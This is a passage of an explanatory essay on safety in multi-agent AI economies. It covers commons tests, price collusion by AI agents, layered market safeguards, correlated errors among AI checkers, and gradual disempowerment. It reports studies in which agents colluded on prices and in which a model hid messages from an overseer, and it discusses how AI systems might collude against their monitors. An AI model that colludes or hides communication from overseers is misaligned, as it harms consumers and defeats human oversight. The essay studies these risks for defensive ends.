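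For conflict, they cite GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues in which AI agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent is tempted to take too much. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five boats can take ten tonnes each every month forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 and recovers only to 80. After the second month it recovers to 40, and in the third month the boats empty the lake. Each boat has then caught 32 tonnes, a total it would have passed in the fourth month by taking ten tonnes a month. Of the 15 models in GovSim, even the most advanced kept the resource from running out in only 54 percent of cases. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

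The hospital case is also a conflict. Before anyone knew whose order would arrive first, all ten hospitals would have done better to agree on 100 doses each.

Experiments on collusion mostly concern prices. In a simulated market described by Baronchelli, Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. This can happen because each program learns how its rival reacts. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price on the first day of the week, it earns $15 that day, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn $5 a day for the rest of the week. The first shop ends the week with $45 instead of $70, so it learns to keep its price high. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and small changes in the wording of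 harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose.

There is similar evidence from real markets. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing programs in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. Stations chose whether to adopt the programs, so other differences between them may explain part of the rise. Existing law may not cover such cases, because nobody made an agreement and it is hard to say that a simple program intended anything.

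Better models alone will not solve conflict and collusion. A more capable agent is better at pursuing its owner's interests, and Hammond and colleagues warn that this can make the outcome worse for everyone else.

### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards for markets of agents because they assume no single measure will be enough. The table applies these layers to the antibiotic shortage.

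| Layer | Main measures | Possible use in the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Verified identities, reputations, deposits, charges and automatic pauses | Discourage hoarding, and pause trade when orders surge |
| Baseline safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, limits on what the agent can reach, and a reliable way to stop it | Let a hospital cancel its agent's order |
| Monitoring | Live tracking of the whole market, independent overseers, staged attacks and tools for reconstructing events | Notice ten agents placing the same unusual order |
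| Regulation | Liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power and international agreements | Settle who compensates the patients |

Stopping one agent may not stop all the work on its task, because it may already have passed parts of the task to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want markets to track delegated work, so that an overseer can stop all of it.

The layers protect well together only if they fail for different reasons. If each one independently missed a tenth of all failures, the four together would miss one in 10,000. But if the traders, the monitors and the regulators' tools all ran on the same model, and a flaw in it defeated every layer in 2 percent of cases, the four together would miss at least 2 percent, however good each layer was otherwise.

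### One purchase, step by step

A hospital's agent needs an identity that nobody can forge before it can buy antibiotics in such a market. A central directory links the agent's cryptographic key to the verified legal name of its owner. Any agent that the hospital's agent creates needs the same kind of identity.

The hospital's agent then compares the reputations of suppliers' agents, based on how they behaved in earlier deals. A dishonest supplier might create a thousand agents to praise the one it sells through, but the directory would show that they all have one owner. If a supplier's agent breaches trust, the market can revoke its identity, freeze its money and flag its past deals for investigators.

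Because a medicine order has serious consequences, the supplier's agent also has to put down a deposit, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose the supplier could gain $6,000 by shipping expired doses, and the overseer would catch it 25 percent of the time. To make cheating unprofitable on average, the deposit must exceed $6,000 / 0.25 = $24,000. If the overseer caught 80 percent of cheats, the deposit would only have to exceed $7,500. Better detection therefore helps small, honest suppliers, which may be unable to tie up $24,000 for every order.

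The market could also charge agents for harm to others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. Suppose a dose costs $20, and the hospital's agent values each extra dose at $30 because it might prevent a shortage. Without a charge, the agent orders 200 extra. If the market adds $15 to every dose above normal use, each extra dose costs $35, so the agent orders only its usual 100, and so do the other nine agents. A hospital with an outbreak might value extra doses at $200 and still buy them, but only if it had the money, so a market for medicine would also need exemptions or rationing.

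Tomašev and colleagues use an easier example, a database that many agents search. A lot of redundant text makes searches more expensive and less accurate for everyone, so an agent would pay a high fee to add text that was 95 percent redundant with existing entries. Even this fee requires a way to measure how useful new information is, and duplicates are sometimes useful.

If orders surge despite the charge, a circuit breaker slows or stops trade. Suppose the limit is 2,000 doses a week, twice the normal number. The seventh order for 300 doses brings the total to 2,100, so the breaker pauses the market and alerts a person, who can ask the supplier to send each hospital 100. A milder breaker might first raise fees or limit how often the fastest agents can act. The first response is automatic because markets can move quickly. In the Flash Crash of 2010, which Baronchelli also discusses, US markets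 plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Agents might learn to stay just below a known limit, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend hidden limits that change.

Once the medicine arrives, a program called a smart contract checks the agreed conditions and releases the payment. For work that is harder to assess, such as a research report, an AI judge would decide whether it meets the terms. The market records each step in a log that nobody can alter.

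Of these measures, identities and logs should come first, because the others depend on them. A bad reputation does not hurt an owner who can return under a new name, and nobody can fairly collect a charge or keep a deposit without a record of who did what.

### Costs, leaks and capture

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety checks use computing power and time, so safer agents may cost more than careless ones. If buyers cannot tell them apart, they will choose the cheaper agents. Certificates could help by letting safe agents charge a premium, but the risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate in advance.

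*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and come home with the day's catch, so fewer captains may turn back the next time. Training more agents to show restraint helps only while the others cannot profit from acting without it, which is why Bariach and Law want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

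Human checking does not scale either. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each deal can check 240 in an eight-hour shift, so a market that handles a million deals a day would need about 4,200 reviewers. Checking one deal in a hundred would take only 42 reviewers but leave 99% of deals unchecked. Highly capable agents might also overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems could help oversee stronger ones, but say researchers do not yet fully understand how safe this would be.

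A market with no links to the outside world would be safest, but the antibiotic market is useful only because a lorry delivers real medicine. Every such link also gives a harmful agent a way to affect the world outside. Links that bring information in are risky too, since someone could hide instructions in a web page that the agents read. Tomašev and colleagues would put a monitored gate on every link and begin with narrow, controllable uses.

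Finally, somebody has to run the directory, hold the deposits and operate the circuit breakers. A powerful company, or the network of agents itself, could seize these controls and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. An attacker gains more from seizing the controls when the market relies more on central enforcement.

### Roles instead of virtue

Evans and colleagues propose "institutional alignment." They argue that human societies rely on lasting institutions with defined roles and rules, rather than on individual virtue. A courtroom works because the judge, the attorneys and the jury each have a particular job, and it keeps working when different people fill those roles. Agents would need digital equivalents of courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies, with some roles held by people and others by AI.

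In the hospital example, one agent could set the purchasing limits, a second could place orders and a third could approve payments. A fault in the second alone would not be enough to cause a huge order. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) develops this idea into a design that separates making rules, carrying out tasks and judging the results, because many existing systems let one agent do all three. The proposal is detailed, but its main case study is also only a design, and Ruan's foundation has a financial interest because the system would use its digital token.

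Evans and colleagues also want AI systems in different institutions to check one another. For instance, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm. If the algorithm selected 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women, the women's rate would be 60 percent of the men's. US agencies treat anything below 80 percent as a warning sign of discrimination. The auditor could find this from the decisions without understanding how the algorithm works. Similarly, a court's AI could check whether an executive agency's AI produces risk assessments that meet constitutional standards. Evans and colleagues think that without such systems, financial regulators would be using spreadsheets to investigate collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms.

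Agents still need to be trustworthy when they fill defined roles. A judge who takes bribes can defeat a well-designed court, and human officials behave well partly because they fear prison or disgrace. An agent may have no comparable fear, so penalties have to reach its owner. An agent's identity therefore matters more than Evans and colleagues suggest. They write that it matters less than the agent's ability to fill a role. Tomašev and colleagues include the alignment of each agent in their second layer, and Bariach and Law also consider it essential.

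AI auditors could also collude with the systems they audit. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model had to hide a message in ordinary text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 percent. Success rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. An auditor that runs on the same model as the agents shares their background knowledge, but it also shares their blind spots. Using a different model may catch other mistakes but make it easier for the agents to hide messages from the auditor.

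### What exists by late 2026?

Many parts of these proposals are familiar from human markets, where exchanges use circuit breakers, companies buy insurance, and governments tax pollution. Nobody has yet combined them into a working system of safeguards for a large, open economy of agents, and Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures still need development.

Experiments by Cartea and colleagues found that making sellers choose from more widely spaced prices can obstruct collusion. Hammond and colleagues, who cite this work, caution that research on preventing collusion has covered only a narrow range of economic settings.

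*Institutional AI* (2026) tested enforced rules in a simulated market where AI agents decided how much to produce. Such agents can collude by dividing the market, so that each specialises in one product and leaves the others to its rivals. The experiment compared three conditions: no rules, a ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and published rules that a program enforced while the market ran, with a permanent log. Agents divided the market less under the enforced rules than under either of the other conditions.

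An overseer can measure such division without knowing what any agent intended, by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares for a product. Two firms with half the sales each score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If one firm has 90 percent and the other has 10 percent, the score is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

The result supports institutional alignment's central claim that enforcing a rule can work better than telling agents to obey it. But the experimenters controlled the whole market. In an open economy, agents could trade elsewhere, hide who owns them or attack the enforcement program.

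### Who enforces the rules across borders?

Suppose a hospital in Kenya rents an agent from an American company and uses it to buy from an Indian supplier in a market based in Ireland. The deal involves four countries, and if it goes wrong, their courts may apply different rules. Tomašev and colleagues call for common standards, so that no country becomes a safe haven for harmful agents, and for ways to verify that countries comply. They leave open whether agent markets should be international or stay within national economies.

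Baronchelli expects that a few large platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, and nobody will have the authority to settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide powers among several institutions, as financial markets do.

Until governments agree, market operators could do some of the enforcement. An operator can keep a deposit it holds without winning a case in a foreign court, and can exclude an agent wherever its owner lives. But this protects only people who deal with that market. It doesn't help a patient whose hospital was not a member, or anyone the operator itself has harmed.

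### Who pays when many agents contributed?

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened without a particular person's action. By that test, no single hospital caused the antibiotic shortage. If any one of the ten agents had ordered 100 doses instead of 300, the total would have been 2,800, still far more than the supplier had.

One alternative is to divide the cost by how much each participant contributed to the problem. Each of the ten agents ordered 200 extra doses, so each hospital would pay a tenth. This is simple because the contributions were alike and the log recorded them. It is much harder to compare a hospital's order with the supplier's alarming message or with a developer's decision to train the agents to stock up. Tomašev and colleagues note that tracing an outcome to earlier actions is difficult even when only one agent is involved.

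There is also a good case for holding the market's operator responsible. It could see all the orders, and a limit of 100 doses per hospital would have prevented the harm at little cost. Making the operator pay would give it a reason to test how agents behave together, which no single hospital can easily do. The operator might respond by excluding risky but useful agents, so the law would have to specify which precautions are enough.

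Tomašev and colleagues take company law as a model. When many employees contribute to a harm, a court can hold the firm liable as a single entity without working out each person's share. A group of agents could have a similar legal status. But the group may form for one task and disperse an hour later, without the assets or registered address that a firm has. Deposits and compulsory insurance would provide money for victims, and insurers could charge more for agents with weak safeguards.

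None of this helps people who do not know they have lost anything. Baronchelli describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In some runs, participants had an equal chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one, yet people with weaker agents rated their deals as fair almost exactly as often as people with stronger agents did. To find such losses, an overseer would have to compare results across the whole market instead of waiting for complaints.

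## Is a world of many AIs safer than a world with one?

Whether many AIs would be safer than one is a separate question from which outcome is more likely. Supporters of a world with many AIs argue that no single failure would be fatal, that the systems could check one another, and that people can inspect messages between agents more easily than the thoughts inside a single agent.

### When one failure is enough

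Suppose ten AI systems each have a 5 percent chance of going badly wrong, independently of one another. If disaster requires more than half of them to fail, because the others can contain the rest, its probability is about three in a million. If any one failure is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single system. Having many systems is therefore much safer against some dangers and about eight times riskier against others. For example, the other systems can absorb one trading system's mistakes, but they may be unable to contain a virus that one system helped someone design.

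Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) concerns dangers that a single actor can unleash. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nearly all have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines a world in which they needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

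Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate on vital matters, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

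If it is true, a world of many AIs has a serious drawback. A single supplier of advanced AI can refuse a dangerous request, but with 200 suppliers a criminal needs only the least careful one to agree. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. Defenders would have more AI too, which helps most where defence is quick. A software company can send a patch to every customer within hours, but a vaccine takes much longer to test, manufacture and distribute.

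Competition can also make each supplier less careful, since a developer that spends three months on a safety test loses its lead if a rival is two months behind. Customers may reward caution when a failure would hurt them, but they have less reason to pay for it when a failure would hurt only strangers.

### Five checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose five AI systems review every change to the software that runs a power grid, and each misses 10 percent of dangerous errors. If their misses are independent, 1 in 100,000 dangerous errors gets past all five (0.1^5). If they are copies that miss exactly the same errors, 1 in 10 gets past all five, so they are no better than one system.

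To calculate what happens in between, we can assume that some errors are harder to spot than others, so that each miss makes the next more likely. Let *m* be the chance that one checker misses an error and *r* the correlation between misses. In a standard model of this kind, if *k* checkers have all missed an error, the chance that the next one misses it too is:

(m(1 − r) + kr) / (1 − r + kr)

Multiplying the chances for all five checkers gives the last column of the table.

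| Correlation (r) | Chance that the fifth misses an error after four have | Errors that all five miss, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 26% | 15 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 299 |
| 0.39 | 75% | 1,410 |
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 |

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 5.1 percent of the 1,000 items, close to the 4.7 percent that the formula above predicts. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges.

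Some of those errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, and several of the models are now old. But better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

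*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

Instead of voting, each of the five checkers could be allowed to halt a change to the power grid, so that only errors all five miss get through. Even at a correlation of 0.39, this cuts the misses from 10,000 to 1,410. But it also causes more false alarms. If each checker wrongly objects to 2 percent of good changes, five independent ones will halt almost 10 percent of them, and someone has to investigate each case.

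Another language model would help less than a checker that works differently, such as a proof checker, a physical test, or an engineer who knows something the models don't. None of these requires AI to have many owners, since a single developer could use all of them.

### Could AI systems be kept from colluding?

A checker might also notice an error and choose not to report it. Drexler argued in 2019 that designers can prevent such collusion even among superintelligent systems that nobody fully trusts, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument. Some systems would propose plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, with advice from competing systems, and separate systems would carry it out and monitor the results.

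Drexler argues that collusion becomes harder when it needs many participants, when a single informer can ruin it, and when the participants have different histories and opposed objectives. It also becomes harder if they can communicate only through a few channels, do not know their wider situation, and face each decision only once. Facing each decision only once removes the threat of retaliation, which pricing programs learn to use to keep prices high.

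An invented example shows why the number of AI systems and the variety among them both matter. Suppose a group of AI systems could seize resources worth 100 and share them equally, with an 80 percent chance of success if none informs on the others. People offer a reward of 20 for informing. With two conspirators, each expects 0.8 × 50 = 40 from staying silent, which is more than the reward. With ten, each expects only 0.8 × 10 = 8, so informing is better. But ten copies of one model may each expect the others to make the same choice. If all ten inform and split the reward, each gets 2, which is less than the 8 each expects if all stay silent.

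The usual objection is that systems much smarter than people would cooperate whenever they all stood to gain. They would not need to share a goal, since two systems with unrelated goals might both prefer half the world's resources to being switched off. They might also predict one another's choices well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages. And they would have to trust people to deliver the reward. Nobody has proved that Drexler's conditions would or would not stop such systems from cooperating.

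In practice, developers are moving away from those conditions. Drexler expected developers to favour varied systems with few connections and no memory of earlier problems, because such systems would give better answers. His argument was mainly about systems that answer questions. Today's largest teams of agents run on one model, share records and work together for days, which makes them more productive but also makes collusion easier. Drexler's design may still be possible, but developers would have to give up some of that productivity.

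AI systems could also harm people through open bargaining. In 1772 Prussia, Austria and Russia preserved the balance of power among themselves by each taking part of Poland. Their rivalry did not protect the Poles, who were too weak to resist. AI agents for competing companies or governments might likewise settle a conflict at the expense of people none of them represents. A balance of power among AI systems protects people only if those people control some of the systems or have something the systems or their owners need.

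### Are messages easier to inspect than thoughts?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a multi-agent system may be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible interactions instead of aligning an opaque system. This argument has some merit. If a log shows one agent asking another to delete a safety record, an investigator can tell that something is wrong without understanding either agent's weights.

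But each agent still has opaque thoughts of its own, and a capable one may reveal little of them in its messages. There can also be too many messages for people to read. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million, and someone reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 15 years to finish them, so other AI systems would have to do most of the reading.

Having many owners can make AIs harder to inspect, since competitors may refuse to show one another their logs, whereas a single developer can record everything its instances write. The safety benefit therefore comes from dividing work among parts that exchange readable messages, which a developer can also do inside a single dominant system.

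### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that needs no rogue system and no conspiracy. In outline, the argument is:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to work, create, pay taxes and fight.
2. AI becomes better or cheaper in these roles, and competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
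3. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers.

**Conclusion:** People could permanently lose control of their future through small improvements in AI, with no sudden leap in its abilities.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is unlikely that everyone would lose power in this way if AI were well aligned. People would stop earning wages, but income would go instead to those who owned companies, land and computers, and governments could tax it. If output grew tenfold, a 10 percent tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. People would also still decide which films, news and AI companions to pay for. The most likely result with well-aligned AI would be an extreme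 concentration of power among a few people.

The same essay asks why the leaders of the main states and AI companies would let themselves be disempowered. There are only dozens of them, and they could ask a truthful AI what was happening and agree to stop it. The essay roughly guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, and that a slow decline would give them time to respond.

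These are good reasons to doubt the most extreme outcome, but they offer little comfort to people without property or high office. A tax helps them only if the government still answers to its citizens. They can use the time only if they still have some way to exert pressure, and striking doesn't work once employers no longer need workers.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as organised opposition. The mere expectation of powerful AI might provoke a major conflict before the AI exists, just as a false rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run that ruins a sound bank. These reactions make a steady, gradual loss of human power less likely, but opposition may fail, and a violent conflict would bring its own dangers.

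Having many AIs does not prevent gradual disempowerment and may speed it up. The most convincing scenario in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* involves about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of others selling products based on their models. Customers choose AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. Cautious people use AI less, so they control a shrinking share of the economy. No company can stop the process alone, because its customers would go elsewhere.

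### The case for and against a singleton

In races between developers, the spread of dangerous abilities and gradual disempowerment, anyone who holds back alone loses out to those who don't. A singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top, could make everyone hold back at once. It would not have to run people's lives. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background rules so unobtrusively that people would hardly notice it.

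Preventing every act of mass destruction could require much more intrusion. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that everyone must wear a device with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. If this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world income. He presents the idea as an extreme case and acknowledges that such surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion.

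A single dominant AI could also make oppressive rule permanent. Suppose a good world government has a 2 percent chance of turning oppressive in each decade. If nobody can ever remove an oppressive government, the chance of living under one after 500 years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. If rebels or outside powers ended half of all oppressive governments each decade, the world would be oppressed only about 4 percent of the time in the long run (0.02 / 0.52). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much safety depends on being able to remove a bad government.

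Even a well-meaning singleton could impose a bad policy everywhere and leave no other society to show that a better policy exists. Bostrom suggests that it could preserve a variety of societies, but it would have to choose to do so. Creating a singleton is also dangerous, because a country that tried to impose one by force could start a war, and the leaders of an AI company could use their models to seize power.

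Many AI systems under a shared authority with narrow powers would probably be safer than a singleton or unrestricted competition. The authority might inspect the largest training runs and stop companies from racing to automate AI research, while leaving other decisions to independent governments. It would be weaker than a singleton and might fail in a crisis, but people would have a better chance of correcting its mistakes.

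### Which safety measures help in which world?

Developers and governments have to choose safety measures before they know whether general AI will arrive as one system or many. The table shows in which case each of the main measures would help.

| Measure | Helps under | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training for each model | Both | People may be unable to change a dominant system's goals later, and a network inherits the flaws of its models |
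| Testing before internal use | Both | A leading model can do harm before release, and a flaw in a popular model affects every agent that runs on it |
| Protecting weights from theft | Both | A thief could run a dominant system without its safeguards, or give dangerous abilities to many more people |
| Requiring several people to approve changes to a model's goals | Mainly single-system | One leader could misuse a dominant model, while rival systems could resist a model that was only one of many |
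| Emergency shutdown of a model | Mainly single-system | It works while one company controls every copy, but other agents in a network may carry on the task |
| Varied checkers, any of which can halt an action | Both | One developer's instances and competing companies' agents can both share blind spots |
| Limits on communication between agents | Both | Copies inside one company can collude, and so can agents from rival companies |
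| Verified identities for agents | Mainly distributed | An open market has many owners to trace, while a single developer already knows which instances it runs |
| Automatic pauses in markets | Mainly distributed | They interrupt chain reactions between agents, but a dominant system might avoid or disable them |
| Deposits and insurance | Mainly distributed | They can pay for limited harms, but no fund could cover a catastrophe caused by a dominant system |
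| Limits on one actor's share of computing power | Both | They slow a leader that is pulling ahead, and stop one group of agents from taking over a market |
| International limits on dangerous training and uses | Both | They reduce the pressure to race, and leave careless developers fewer countries to move to |
| Broad ownership of AI companies | Both | It gives people an income and some influence when their work loses value, whether one company dominates or many compete |
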